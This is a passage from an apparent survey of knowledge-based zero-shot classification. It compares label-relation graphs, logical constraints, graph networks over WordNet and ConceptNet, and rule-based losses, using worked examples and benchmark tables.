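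When all the class scores are equal, this graph ranks the animals by the same product of attribute probabilities as the fixed table does, so it's not surprising that the graph brought no gain on unseen animals. Deng and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 38.5%, against 40.5% for the 2009 method. They had to approximate the earlier method's kernel, which may account for some of the difference. Switching to image features from a pretrained deep network raised their accuracy to 44.2%.

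The hierarchy helped more in an experiment on ImageNet, where all 1,000 test classes were seen but most of the training labels were too general. Deng and colleagues replaced 90% of the specific labels with the parent class, so that many huskies were labelled only "dog". A softmax classifier trained only on the remaining specific labels got 26.2% right. A softmax trained on all the labels got 52.9%, even though it wrongly treated "dog" and "husky" as mutually exclusive, and the HEX model got 55.3%. Of the HEX model's 29.1-point gain over the first softmax, 26.7 points came from training on the extra labelled pictures and 2.4 from relating the labels correctly. With 99% of the labels replaced, the HEX model and the second softmax tied at 41.5%.

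### Rules that are only partly true

A HEX graph has to either require or forbid the label "furry" for antelopes. *Probabilistic Label Relation Graphs with Ising Models* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2015) describes antelopes as "sort of" furry, but less so than grizzly bears, and uses a probabilistic version, pHEX, that allows for such cases. pHEX multiplies an assignment's weight by a number q between 0 and 1 for each edge the assignment breaks. When q = 0, pHEX is the same as the hard HEX graph, and when q = 1, the edge has no effect.

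In the dog, puppy and cat example, q = 0.1 gives marginals of 0.63 for dog, 0.56 for puppy and 0.47 for cat. The marginals for dog and cat now add up to slightly more than 1, so the model no longer guarantees consistency. Redundant edges also start to affect the result. An exclusion edge between puppy and cat changes nothing in the hard graph, because the other two edges already imply it, but in the soft graph it would multiply the weight of "puppy, cat" by q a second time.

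If an animal looks smooth in a photograph, the odds for furry might be 1 to 10. If both the grizzly and the antelope must be furry, those odds multiply the weight of each by 0.1, so furriness does not separate them. With q = 0.02 for the grizzly and 0.67 for the antelope, the factors become 0.12 and 0.77, so the smooth coat now counts heavily against the grizzly but only a little against the antelope.

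Ding and colleagues tested this on Animals with Attributes and on aPascal/aYahoo, a collection of everyday objects with 20 seen classes, 12 unseen ones and 64 attributes. They compared three models:

- HEX, with yes-or-no attributes and hard edges.
- pHEX with the same attributes and one strength for all the edges.
- pHEX with edge strengths that follow the degrees in the attribute table.

The soft graphs generally beat the hard one. The difference was statistically significant for q from 0.67 down to about 0.002 on the animals, and from 0.30 to 0.02 on the objects. Using graded strengths instead of a single strength added another 2 points on the animals and 1 on the objects. The paper gives the accuracies only as plots, which run from about 44% to 52% for animals and from 17% to 22% for objects.

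This comparison partly separates the effect of knowledge from the effect of how a model uses it, which is rarely possible. The first two models have the same facts, so the second model's gain over the first comes from softer enforcement and from a different inference method, since pHEX computes its marginals only approximately. The extra 1 or 2 points come from adding the degrees. On aPascal/aYahoo, the degrees are averages of annotations on individual images, apparently including the test images of the unseen classes, which would make the degrees unusually well matched to the test.

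Making the rules soft also helped when they were correct, as with WordNet's rule that huskies are dogs. In the ImageNet experiment with vague labels, pHEX beat HEX by 2, 3 and 8 points when 90%, 95% and 99% of the labels were vague. Ding and colleagues think that hard edges make it difficult for training to recover from early mistakes about which dogs are huskies.

All these accuracies are now outdated. FLPN, the 2026 network described in earlier sections, reached 62.2% accuracy on the unseen classes of AWA2, even though it could also choose seen classes.

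### Output layers that guarantee consistency

Later work kept the guarantee and looked for layers that could be added on top of any network. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (2020) introduces one for hierarchies, which sets each class's output to the highest score among the class and all its subclasses. For the photograph from the previous section, with scores of 0.7 for tiger and 0.4 for carnivore, the layer outputs 0.7 for both. Giunchiglia and colleagues explain that a loss designed for the layer trains it together with the network.

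The semantic probabilistic layer of Ahmed and colleagues accepts any rule in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". It computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is a probability distribution over the labels (unrelated to the q of pHEX), c is 1 if the labels satisfy the rules and 0 if not, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This looks like the HEX formula, but q can also learn that certain labels tend to occur together. Ahmed and colleagues build both q and c as circuits, which are networks of sums and products, arranged so that Z takes one pass to compute, in time linear in the size of the circuit. A complicated rule may need a large circuit.

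If q treats the two labels as independent, the tiger photograph has a legal weight of 0.58. Renormalising gives tiger 0.28/0.58 = 0.48 and carnivore 0.40/0.58 = 0.69. Both layers obey the rule exactly, but the maximum layer leaves the tiger score at 0.7, while renormalising cuts it by almost a third. Guaranteeing consistency therefore doesn't settle which of two conflicting scores to believe. When the only question is which species a picture shows, the maximum layer cannot change the answer at test time, because it leaves the scores of the most specific classes unchanged, so any benefit has to come from training with the layer in place.

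Neither layer was tested on unseen classes. The first was built for hierarchical multi-label classification, and Ahmed and colleagues evaluated theirs on that task, pathfinding and preference prediction. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) extends the approach to constraints on numbers. Of the systems with hard guarantees described here, only HEX has zero-shot results, and those are from 2014 and 2015.

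### Evaluating a written explanation

All these methods need someone to write the rules in a formal language. *Zero-Shot Classification by Logical Reasoning on Natural Language Explanations* (Han, Pei and colleagues, 2022) presents CLORE, a system that starts from ordinary sentences instead. For example, one sentence describes the sage thrasher, a bird, by its short, straight bill, yellow eyes and long tail. CLORE works in four steps.

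1. A pretrained language model, RoBERTa, encodes the sentence, and an attention network picks out a few phrases that serve as attributes.
2. A small network assigns probabilities to a fixed list of logical trees, which join the phrases with "and" and "or".
3. Each phrase gets a score for how well it matches the best-fitting part of the input, for instance one patch of a photograph.
4. The trees combine the scores, with the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", and CLORE averages the results using the trees' probabilities.

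If the bill scores 0.8, the eyes 0.6 and the tail 0.9, a tree that joins all three with "and" gives 0.6, and one that joins them with "or" gives 0.9. If these trees have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the sentence scores 0.63. CLORE then adjusts this score for how certain the wording is ("always" or "maybe") and uses the best sentence for each class. It can recognize an unseen class from a sentence alone, as long as it has learned in training to match phrases like "yellow eyes" to inputs.

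Han and colleagues first tested CLORE on CLUES, a collection of classification tasks over tables of features, with some tasks held out of training. CLORE got 57.4% right, compared with 45.8% for a version that simply adds up the phrase scores, with no logical trees. ExEnt, a model that reads the explanation and the input together and has no explicit logic, got 54.8%. With extra pretraining on synthetic tasks, CLORE got 55.2%, the version without trees 49.8% and ExEnt 52.7%. So the trees add 5 to 12 points within CLORE's own design, but CLORE beats ExEnt by only about 2.5 points. The two models did about equally well on tasks whose explanations mention one attribute each, and CLORE's lead grew as more of the explanations combined several, where one would expect logic to help.

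CLORE's parses are sometimes wrong. It parsed "Age group above 40 ensures liver patient" into "group above 40" and "ensures liver", but the second is part of the conclusion, not an attribute.

Han and colleagues collected 991 sentences from Wikipedia about the 200 bird species in the CUB image dataset and tested on 50 unseen species in the generalised setting.

| Model | Unseen | Seen | H |
|---|---|---|---|
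| TF-VAEGAN with the same sentences | 4.7 | 39.1 | 8.3 |
| CLORE | 6.6 | 51.1 | 11.7 |
| CLIP, last layer tuned | 34.3 | 41.2 | 37.4 |
| CLIP, fully tuned | 29.9 | 66.9 | 41.3 |
| CLORE with CLIP's image encoder | 39.1 | 65.8 | 49.1 |

TF-VAEGAN was a leading zero-shot method on these birds. CLORE beats it by 1.9 points on unseen species. Giving CLORE CLIP's image encoder adds 32.5 points. With that encoder, CLORE is still 4.8 points ahead of the better CLIP baseline on unseen species. That lead might come from the logic or from matching phrases to separate image patches. The bird results don't include the version without trees, which could distinguish between these explanations.

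### A penalty in training or a constraint at prediction?

*On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches mathematically. For each input, the model picks one label and a rule excludes some labels. The violation V is the average probability the model gives to excluded labels, and the error R is the average probability it gives to wrong labels.

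Training with a penalty minimises R + ρV, where ρ is the weight of the rule. This narrows the set of models that training can produce, which makes overfitting to a small training set less likely. The effect may be modest. In an example by Wang and colleagues with a linear classifier, ten labels and a rule that excludes one of them, the complexity term in the bound shrinks by at most about 3%. The penalty also introduces a bias. The penalised model can have a higher error than the best unpenalised model, by up to ρ times the difference between the unpenalised model's violation and the lowest achievable violation. With ρ = 0.5 and a difference of 0.1, the increase is up to 5 percentage points. Error can increase even if the rule is always true, because a model of limited flexibility may be unable to reduce the violation without losing some correct predictions.

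Constrained prediction does not change the trained model. It subtracts μ from the score of every excluded label. If the rule is always true, μ can be infinite, and the cross-entropy (the usual training loss, −log of the probability of the right label) then falls by exactly the average of −log(1 − violation) over the inputs, where violation is the probability the model gives to excluded labels. For a single label, −log(1 − violation) is the semantic loss. Constrained prediction therefore helps more when the model often breaks the rule, whereas a training penalty is meant to remove those violations before prediction.

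If the rule is sometimes false, some μ above 0 improves the cross-entropy if and only if the model violates the rule more often than the true labels do. For example, suppose the model gives excluded labels an average probability of 20%, and the rule is wrong for 5% of images. Wang and colleagues' bound then guarantees an improvement for any positive μ up to about 3.9, with the largest guaranteed improvement at μ = ln 4, or about 1.4.

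Wang and colleagues do not discuss unseen classes. Their argument for penalties assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution, which is false by design in zero-shot learning, but their condition for constrained prediction holds for any fixed model and any test images. This condition also covers calibrated stacking, which subtracts a constant from the scores of seen classes and so acts like the unreliable rule "this image shows an unseen class". For softmax scores, some such constant lowers the cross-entropy exactly when the model's average probability for seen classes is higher than the share of test images that show them.

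Enforcing a rule both in training and at prediction time can be pointless. If the rule is wrong for 5% of images and the model is flexible enough to satisfy it completely, a constraint at prediction time brings no further improvement after training with a penalty weight of 20 or more.

No amount of evidence can outweigh a wrong hard rule. With an infinite μ, every image whose true label is excluded gets a wrong answer. In a HEX graph, a wrong rule doesn't always force a wrong answer, but it can still greatly reduce the odds of the true label. If the attribute table wrongly lists zebras as having no stripes, and the odds of stripes in a photograph are 99 to 1, zebra's odds against its competitors fall by a factor of 99. With a soft edge and q = 0.1, they fall by a factor of about 9. The mistake affects every clear picture of a zebra, and if zebra is an unseen class, the training and validation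 data contain no labelled zebras that could reveal it.

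## How does a commonsense knowledge graph supply a classifier for an unseen class?

The rules described so far adjust existing class scores, whereas a graph network computes the classifier weights needed to produce a score. For the unseen class "zebra", it computes the missing row of weights from nearby concepts in a knowledge graph. *Zero-shot Recognition via Semantic Embeddings and Knowledge Graphs* (Wang, Ye and Gupta, 2018) introduced the network that most later work builds on, usually called GCNZ. It is a graph convolutional network, so its layers mix each node's vector with those of its neighbours. On ImageNet, it works as follows.

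1. Each class is a node in a WordNet graph of about 30,000 nodes. The node starts with the word vector of the class name.
2. A layer averages each node's vector with its neighbours' vectors, multiplies the result by a table of weights that all nodes share, and applies a simple non-linear function. GCNZ has six layers.
3. The last layer outputs 2,048 numbers per node, as many as one row of weights in the image classifier ResNet-50. ResNet-50 has already learned the rows of the 1,000 seen classes from photographs, and training reduces the squared difference between those rows and the outputs.
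4. For an unseen class, the output at its node becomes its row.

A layer computes Z = σ(ÂXΘ), where X holds one vector per node, Â holds the averaging weights, Θ is the shared table, and σ is the non-linear function.

Photographs influence the graph network only through the 1,000 learned rows, so the network has just 1,000 training examples. Many mappings from word vectors to rows would fit so few examples. The graph narrows the choice by making neighbouring classes share information.

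### One averaging step

In an invented graph, "equine" has edges to "horse", a seen class, and "zebra", an unseen class. Each word vector has two numbers.

| Node | Start | Nodes in the average | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | (0.9, 0.1) | horse, equine | (0.75, 0.35) |
| equine | (0.6, 0.6) | all three | (0.60, 0.40) |
| zebra | (0.3, 0.5) | zebra, equine | (0.45, 0.55) |

Suppose training on the seen classes produces a Θ that doubles the first number and keeps the second. The row for horse is then (1.5, 0.35) and the row for zebra is (0.9, 0.55). A photograph with features (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.615 for horse and 0.675 for zebra, so the classifier labels it zebra. A second step would also add part of the horse vector to the zebra vector through "equine".

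GCNZ runs the propagation once and produces an ordinary classifier. *Multi-Label Zero-Shot Learning with Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2017) instead runs it separately for every image. Its network gives each label an initial belief, a vector of five numbers, and passes these beliefs along WordNet relations from seen to unseen labels. This suits pictures with several labels, where evidence for "sea" can count as evidence for "ship".

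### How much did the graph add to the word vectors?

Wang and colleagues compared GCNZ with a method that maps word vectors directly to image features, using the same image encoder and word vectors for both. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet's two-step classes when the only permitted answers are unseen classes.

| Word vectors | Direct mapping | GCNZ |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 7.8% | 18.5% |
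| FastText | 9.8% | 18.7% |
| word2vec, trained on Google News | 13.0% | 18.3% |

The graph network's advantage is 10.7 points with the worst word vectors and 5.3 with the best. Better word vectors therefore seem to already contain some of the information the graph supplies. The two methods also differ in architecture and loss, so even the 5.3 points may not all come from WordNet.

The graph's advantage also disappears as classes get farther from the seen ones. EXEM, an earlier method, uses no graph and predicts a class's average image features from its word vector. With the same type of image encoder, GCNZ scored 18.5% on the two-step classes and EXEM scored 12.5%. Their scores were 3.8% and 3.6% on the three-step classes, and 1.7% and 1.8% on the full set. GCNZ uses the same hierarchy that defines these steps, which may favour it on the nearest classes.

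A different experiment used NELL, a knowledge graph that a program extracted from web pages, and 88 unseen classes. GCNZ scored 10.8% with the real graph and 1.0% with random edges, about the same as guessing. ConSE, which uses word vectors and no graph, scored 7.7%. GCNZ's 3-point lead over ConSE is a fairer estimate of what the knowledge adds than the almost ten-point drop with random edges, because averaging over random neighbours also destroys the information in the word vectors. Removing 5% to 10% of the graph's edges made almost no difference to GCNZ's accuracy, but removing more than 30% lowered it sharply.

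### Over-smoothing

Averaging spreads information, but it also makes the nodes more alike. In the small graph above, the difference between horse and zebra is (0.6, −0.4) at the start and (0.3, −0.2) after one step. Each further step halves it, and after six steps in total it is about (0.009, −0.006). The tables of weights between the averaging steps can enlarge the remaining difference, but the network has to tell the classes apart by smaller and smaller differences. This effect is called over-smoothing.

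Kampffmeyer, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Propagation for Zero-Shot Learning*, argue that smoothing is especially harmful in GCNZ. Graph convolutional networks were designed to sort nodes into groups, which smoothing makes easier, but GCNZ has to produce a different row of weights for every class. In their tests on the two-step classes, accuracy fell from 24.8% with one hidden layer to 24.2% with two and 23.9% with three.

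Wang and colleagues had found the opposite on the NELL graph, where accuracy rose from 5.3% with two layers to 8.2% with four and 10.8% with six. However, their networks differed in width as well as depth. The graph may also matter. They built it from paths of up to seven edges between classes with images, so two layers may often have been too few to reach any seen class.

A shallow network avoids the blurring but cannot use distant classes. Dense Graph Propagation (DGP), by Kampffmeyer and colleagues, solves this by adding direct edges. Its first layer connects every class to all its descendants in the hierarchy, and its second to all its ancestors. DGP also learns a weight for each distance. In the second layer, a class's own vector gets a weight of 0.49, its parents 0.32, its grandparents 0.10, and more distant ancestors about 0.05 or less. The predicted rows then stay fixed while the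 image encoder trains on photographs of seen classes, so that its features fit those rows.

DGP reached 26.6% on the two-step classes, compared with 19.8% for GCNZ. It also scored higher on the three-step classes (6.3% vs. 4.1%) and the full set (3.0% vs. 1.8%). The paper's control experiments show what produced the 6.8-point gain on the two-step classes.

| Network | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
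| GCNZ as published | 19.8% | |
| GCNZ rewritten and trained ten times as long | 23.5% | +3.7 |
| One hidden layer and plain averaging (SGCN) | 24.8% | +1.3 |
| SGCN with the image encoder tuned to the predicted rows | 26.2% | +1.4 |
| DGP, also tuned | 26.6% | +0.4 |

More than half of the improvement came from the new implementation and longer training. DGP's dense connections added 0.4 points. This gain is small but probably real, since the accuracies of both networks varied by less than 0.1 points over three runs.

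Adding the new classes also lowered accuracy on the seen classes. ResNet-50 labels 75.1% of images of the seen classes correctly. When Kampffmeyer and colleagues used predicted rows and added the two-step classes as permitted answers, accuracy on the same images was 54.6% with DGP and 38.3% with GCNZ. On images of unseen classes in this setting, the simpler SGCN was more accurate than DGP (11.9% versus 10.3%).

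*Semantic Enhanced Knowledge Graph for Large-Scale Zero-Shot Learning* (2022) tackles over-smoothing with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that each node keeps part of its earlier vector no matter how many layers follow.

### From WordNet to ConceptNet

WordNet's hierarchy places a jet ski among the vehicles, but it has no edge showing that people ride one on water. ConceptNet has many such edges, but the earlier networks DGP and GCNZ are poorly suited to it. DGP needs a hierarchy with ancestors and descendants, and GCNZ has to process the whole graph during training, which takes a great deal of computation with millions of edges. Nayak and Bach's ZSL-KG processes a small sample of the graph around each class.

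ZSL-KG samples a class's neighbours by taking random walks from the class's node, with 20 steps and 10 restarts, and counting how often it visits each neighbour. It keeps the 50 most visited, then up to 100 for each of those (twice as many on ImageNet). The walks favour concepts with many short connections to the class over ones that share a single edge with it.

ZSL-KG then combines the neighbours with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The transformer adjusts each neighbour's vector based on the others before ZSL-KG averages them, so the contribution of "stripes" can depend on whether "hooves" or "claws" is also present. With plain averaging, "stripes" adds the same vector whatever the other neighbours are.

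Nayak and Bach tested ZSL-KG on three image and three text datasets. In OntoNotes and BBN, the task is to identify the type of a name in a sentence. The networks train on broad types such as "location" and must also predict narrow ones such as "city". Strict accuracy counts an answer as correct only if it gives exactly the right set of types. SNIPS-NLU contains requests to a voice assistant, including two unseen kinds. The image datasets are AWA2, ImageNet and aPascal/aYahoo, the collection of everyday objects from the previous section.

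The table separates the choice of graph from the choice of network. SGCN uses WordNet with plain averaging. The next column keeps the averaging but replaces WordNet with sampled neighbours from ConceptNet, and ZSL-KG then replaces the averaging with the transformer.

| Dataset and measure | Best WordNet network | SGCN | ConceptNet, plain averaging | ZSL-KG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes, strict accuracy | 42.64 (SGCN) | 42.64 | 42.19 | 45.21 |
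| BBN, strict accuracy | 24.91 (SGCN) | 24.91 | 27.44 | 26.69 |
| SNIPS-NLU, accuracy | 82.47 (GCNZ) | 50.27 | 84.78 | 88.98 |
| AWA2, H | 75.09 (DGP) | 73.67 | 73.08 | 74.58 |
| aPascal/aYahoo, H | 58.14 (GCNZ) | 56.78 | 60.45 | 61.57 |
| ImageNet, full set plus seen classes | 1.5 (SGCN) | 1.5 | 1.78 | 1.74 |

ZSL-KG beats the best WordNet network on five of the six datasets, though its lead on BBN is smaller than its standard error of 2.41 points. On AWA2 it scores lower than DGP, mainly because DGP labels 71.3% of the unseen animals correctly and ZSL-KG labels 66.8%. It is also slightly behind DGP on ImageNet's two-step classes, with 26.3% against 26.6%.

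On OntoNotes, the entire gain comes from the transformer, since switching to ConceptNet lowered accuracy by 0.45 points. On aPascal/aYahoo, most of the gain comes from ConceptNet. This makes sense if a hierarchy is a good guide to which animals look alike but a poor one for a mixture of people, vehicles and furniture.

Nayak and Bach write that switching from WordNet to ConceptNet adds as much as 6.7 points, which matches the average difference between the SGCN column and the next one in their table. Nearly all of that average comes from SNIPS-NLU, where the difference is 34.5 points. SNIPS-NLU has two unseen classes, so SGCN's 50.27% is no better than guessing, and its standard error over five runs is 14 points. GCNZ reached 82.47% with the same WordNet graph, so the graph is very unlikely to explain SGCN's low score. Without SNIPS-NLU, ConceptNet adds 1.1 points on average and the transformer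 adds another 1.0.

ZSL-KG ignores the labels on ConceptNet's edges. It uses the connection between "zebra" and "savanna", but not the label "lives in". A variant with separate weights for each type of edge did much worse on images, with an H of 48.0 on AWA2 and 31.6 on aPascal/aYahoo. ConceptNet therefore seems to serve here more as a list of associated concepts than as a set of facts.

Nayak and Bach also compare ZSL-KG with methods that use attributes. On aPascal/aYahoo, it reaches an H of 61.6, 14 points above the best of them. But GCNZ with plain WordNet beats that same method by more than 10 points, so ConceptNet accounts for little of the lead. They suspect that ZSL-KG benefits from first learning its class vectors on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which attribute methods cannot do because those classes have no attributes. On AWA2, which has a richer list of attributes, the best attribute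 method scores higher than ZSL-KG, 76.8 to 74.6.

### Adding ConceptNet to attributes

*Improving Zero Shot Learning Baselines with Commonsense Knowledge* tests whether ConceptNet adds much to a model that already has attributes. It trains a network on about 500,000 ConceptNet edges, without images, to distinguish real edges from corrupted ones. It then joins the vector the network learns for each class to that class's attributes or word vector, and gives the result to an existing zero-shot method.

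The paper uses two such methods. DeZSL maps the class description into the space of image features, and Relation Network uses a small network to score each image-description pair. The table shows the accuracy when the classifier can choose only among unseen classes.

| Method and dataset | Attributes | With ConceptNet | With WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeZSL, AWA1 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 67.1 |
| DeZSL, AWA2 | 65.3 | 68.7 | 60.8 |
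| DeZSL, aPascal/aYahoo | 25.5 | 34.5 | 20.2 |
| Relation Network, AWA1 | 56.5 | 60.5 | 47.1 |
| Relation Network, AWA2 | 44.1 | 56.6 | 41.3 |
| Relation Network, aPascal/aYahoo | 28.9 | 29.2 | 24.0 |

The WordNet column serves as a control because it puts a different graph through the same procedure. Accuracy falls in every row, so the gains do not come simply from a longer class vector. WordNet can still be useful, since DGP does well with it, but DGP learns from the graph and the image classifier together, whereas these vectors are trained only to predict edges.

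The gains from ConceptNet range from 0.2 to 12.4 points. The largest was for Relation Network on AWA2, which started 21 points behind DeZSL with the same attributes, so part of the gain may come from correcting a weak baseline. Adding ConceptNet to word vectors gave gains of 1.2 to 2.3 points in five of six cases and 6.7 in the other. The paper does not report how much results vary across repeated runs, or test the models when seen classes are also allowed as answers.

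### Which kinds of knowledge helped?

In *Benchmarking Knowledge-driven Zero-shot Learning*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2021) keep the recognition method fixed and change only the knowledge. They built a graph for AWA2 and for two new subsets of ImageNet: ImNet-A, with 28 seen and 52 unseen animals, and ImNet-O, with 10 seen and 25 unseen classes of general objects. Each "basic graph" contains the class hierarchy and attributes. The other versions add class names, ConceptNet facts or logical axioms.

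TransE, an embedding method, turns each graph into class vectors. It represents the fact "zebra has stripes" by choosing vectors such that zebra + has ≈ stripes. One of two recognition methods then uses the class vectors. DeViSE maps images into the space of class vectors. OntoZSL, an earlier system from the same group, trains a generator to produce artificial image features from a class vector, so it can make features for zebras and train an ordinary classifier on them.

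These are the results for OntoZSL. The first three columns of numbers give accuracy when only unseen classes are permitted answers.

| Knowledge | AWA2 | ImNet-A | ImNet-O | AWA2, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (better of two kinds) | 45.4 | 27.8 | 24.7 | 43.2 |
| Hierarchy | 38.9 | 33.3 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Attributes | 58.5 | 37.9 | 33.0 | 50.9 |
| Basic graph (hierarchy and attributes) | 62.7 | 38.2 | 32.1 | 54.7 |
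| Basic graph and class names | 59.2 | 38.6 | 32.6 | 52.7 |
| Basic graph and ConceptNet | 54.6 | 35.2 | 29.4 | 48.4 |
| Basic graph and logical axioms | 54.7 | – | – | 50.2 |

Attributes contribute the most to accuracy. Combining them with the hierarchy raised accuracy by 4.2 points on AWA2, barely raised it on ImNet-A, and lowered it slightly on ImNet-O. Class names made little difference on the ImageNet subsets and lowered accuracy on AWA2. ConceptNet facts lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points on all three datasets.

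With DeViSE, ConceptNet raised these accuracies by 0.7 to 2.3 points over the basic graph. But when the classifier could also choose seen classes, H on AWA2 fell from 11.9 to 0.8.

One possible reason is that the AWA2 graph has far more facts from ConceptNet (10,546) than attribute facts (1,562). TransE has to fit them all in the same vectors, so the vectors may mostly reflect facts that have nothing to do with appearance. ZSL-KG trains its class vectors to match an image classifier, so it can learn to ignore such facts.

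The logical axioms state that two classes, or a class and an attribute, exclude each other. Geng and colleagues added them because zebras and tigers share many attributes, and an axiom that nothing is both should help to separate them. However, TransE represents "disjoint with" like any other relation, as a vector d added to the first class to reach the second. If the graph lists the axiom in both directions, the vectors must satisfy zebra + d ≈ tiger and tiger + d ≈ zebra. Adding the two gives 2d ≈ 0, so the best fit gives zebra and tiger the same vector. The poor result may therefore be due to the encoding rather than the logic.

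Rules helped in two of the benchmark's text tasks, where they connect an unseen relation to seen ones. For instance, if x is the brother of y and y is the father of z, then x is the uncle of z. In TransE this becomes brother + father ≈ uncle, which gives a vector for "uncle" without any training sentences about uncles. In recognising unseen relations in sentences, OntoZSL scored 11.0% with word vectors, 35.8% with vectors from a knowledge graph and 36.2% with vectors computed from rules. When seen relations were also possible answers, the rules raised H from 15.7 to 19.6.

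The largest effect came from applying rules directly. In a task of completing missing facts, five unseen relations were the inverses of seen ones, as "student of" is the inverse of "student". Inferring answers from this rule raised the share of correct first answers from 28.6% to 55.3%. The rule's conclusion is the unseen relation itself, whereas a disjointness axiom can only count against a class.

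Geng and colleagues also ran GCNZ. On AWA2 it scored 37.4% with the hierarchy alone and 63.0% with attribute nodes added, a gain of 25.6 points. Yet Kampffmeyer and colleagues got 70.7% from GCNZ on the same ten unseen animals without any attributes. They trained it on the classifier rows of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while the benchmark's AWA2 graph has only 100 classes, 40 of them seen. If that difference explains the gap, the additional training classes improved accuracy more than the 85 attributes did.

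### Graphs from language models

These accuracies date from 2018 to 2021 and are now outdated. Since then, language models have made the knowledge much easier to obtain. ConceptNet has no entry for some of the more specific classes in Geng and colleagues' benchmark, but a language model can write facts about almost any class. *Knowledge Graph-Enhanced Zero-Shot Topic Classification* (2026), which deals with texts, describes KGGen, a tool that uses a language model to extract facts in several stages. Older extraction programs tended to give the same relation many different names.

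For images, *A Zero-shot Learning Method Based on Large Language Models* (2025) uses ChatGPT to describe unseen classes. The system generates image features to match the descriptions, then classifies with a graph convolutional network. Such a system uses both the language model's knowledge and the graph's structure, so beating word vectors does not by itself show that the graph helps. Testing that requires a matched baseline that gives the recogniser the same facts as plain sentences.

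## Do rule-based losses improve recognition of unseen animals, birds and scenes?

Networks trained with rule-based losses usually recognise more unseen classes than the same networks without them. The gain has reached 14 points on the animals of AWA2, but part of it comes from attributes that the baseline lacked. In other experiments, much of the gain comes from unlabelled test images or from rules that contain no facts about any class. Where researchers added the class hierarchy as a separate step, it contributed about one point.

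### Rules about sets of classes

Sikka, Huang and colleagues introduced a loss called CSNL in *Zero-Shot Learning with Knowledge Enhanced Visual Semantic Embeddings* (2020). Their baseline is a plain visual-semantic embedding. Two linear maps project the image features and the word vector of each class name into a shared space, and a softmax over all seen and unseen classes turns the similarities into probabilities. "Carnivore" and "stripes" also have word vectors, so the network can score an image against them in the same way.

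CSNL adds two kinds of rule. A hypernym is a broader term, such as "carnivore" for "tiger".

- **Hypernym rule:** isA(x, carnivore) → inside(x, carnivores). If an image scores high for "carnivore", its class probabilities should lie on the carnivores.
- **Attribute rule:** isA(x, striped) ↔ inside(x, striped classes). An image should score high for "striped" if and only if its class probabilities lie on the striped classes.

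"Inside" is the sum of the probabilities of the classes in the set, multiplied by a constant. Suppose a photograph gets 0.45 for cat and 0.45 for tiger. Before scaling, the sum is 0.90, so the network can give "feline" a high score even though neither class scores above 0.45. The usual fuzzy reading of "there is a feline class that fits" would give only 0.70, because it doesn't account for the classes being mutually exclusive.

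The rule "a tiger is a carnivore" can directly lower the tiger score but not raise it. CSNL's hypernym rule runs in the opposite direction, from "carnivore" to a set of classes that includes unseen ones. Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.3 for tiger, 0.1 for an unseen lynx and 0.6 for animals that are not carnivores. If the "carnivore" score is high, the rule raises the scores of both cats. The derivative of the summed tiger and lynx probabilities is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 with respect to tiger's raw score and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 with respect to lynx's, so the effect on the unseen class is a third as strong.

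Sikka and colleagues also tried rules for single classes, with unlabelled test images available in training. The results on AWA2 were the same as the baseline's, with 49.3% accuracy on unseen classes and an H of 42.2. With rules for sets of classes, accuracy was 71.4% and H was 64.0.

### Two ways to satisfy "if and only if"

The attribute rule has a separate problem, because its truth value can fall below 1 even when its two sides have equal values. With product operators, the truth of "a if and only if b" is (1 − a + ab)(1 − b + ab). When a and b both equal t, this becomes (1 − t + t²)², which is 1 at t = 0 and t = 1 but only 0.56 at t = 0.5.

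Early in training, a network scores both statements near 0.5. The rule pushes both scores towards 1 if they are 0.51 and towards 0 if they are 0.49. Suppose "striped" and "one of the striped classes" both start at 0.51 on a photograph of a horse. The rule pushes both scores up, so once the network can detect that the horse has no stripes, it has to bring them back down through 0.5, where the rule's truth is lowest.

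CSNL therefore delays each rule until the network predicts one side of it with fair confidence. It converts each truth value t to log-odds, ln(t/(1 − t)), which are 0 when t is 0.5. It rewrites "tiger → feline" as "not tiger, or feline", adds a margin c to the log-odds of both parts, and subtracts c from the log-odds of the result.

With c = 4 and both scores at 0.5, the margin raises the truth of the rule from 0.75 to 0.98, so the rule contributes almost nothing to the loss. If the tiger score is 0.999 and the feline score stays at 0.5, the truth is 0.51 with the margin and 0.50 without it, so the rule applies at nearly full strength.

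The margin starts high and falls during training. On AWA2, a final value of 4 worked best. At 5 or more, the rules never took effect, and accuracy stayed at the baseline's 47.3%. At 2 or less, the network could learn to label every animal "tiger" and every group "carnivore", which satisfies the hypernym rule perfectly. Removing the margins lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 55.9%, again with test images included in training.

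### Was it the attributes or the logic?

With no test images used in training, the hypernym rules raised accuracy on AWA2's unseen classes from 47.3% to 51.3%, the attribute rules to 59.6%, and both together to 61.0%. The baseline used word vectors but no attributes, while the attribute rules added 85 facts about every animal, including the ten unseen ones. The 12.3-point gain from the attribute rules therefore combines the effect of this extra information with the effect of using it in rules.

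Results for another method, DEM (Zhang, Xiang and Gong, 2017), help to separate the two. DEM maps class descriptions into the space of image features and uses no logic. Sikka and colleagues ran it with word vectors. The figures for DEM with attributes come from *PROTOtypical Logic Tensor Networks (PROTO-LTN) for Zero Shot Learning* (Martone, Manigrasso and colleagues, 2022). The table gives accuracy when only unseen classes are permitted answers.

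| Method | Class information | AWA2 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSNL's baseline | word vectors | 47.3 | 15.9 |
| CSNL, hypernym rules | word vectors, hierarchy | 51.3 | 23.5 |
| CSNL, attribute rules | word vectors, attributes | 59.6 | 29.3 |
| CSNL, both | all three | 61.0 | 32.5 |
| DEM | word vectors | 59.9 | 19.6 |
| DEM | attributes | 67.1 | 51.7 |

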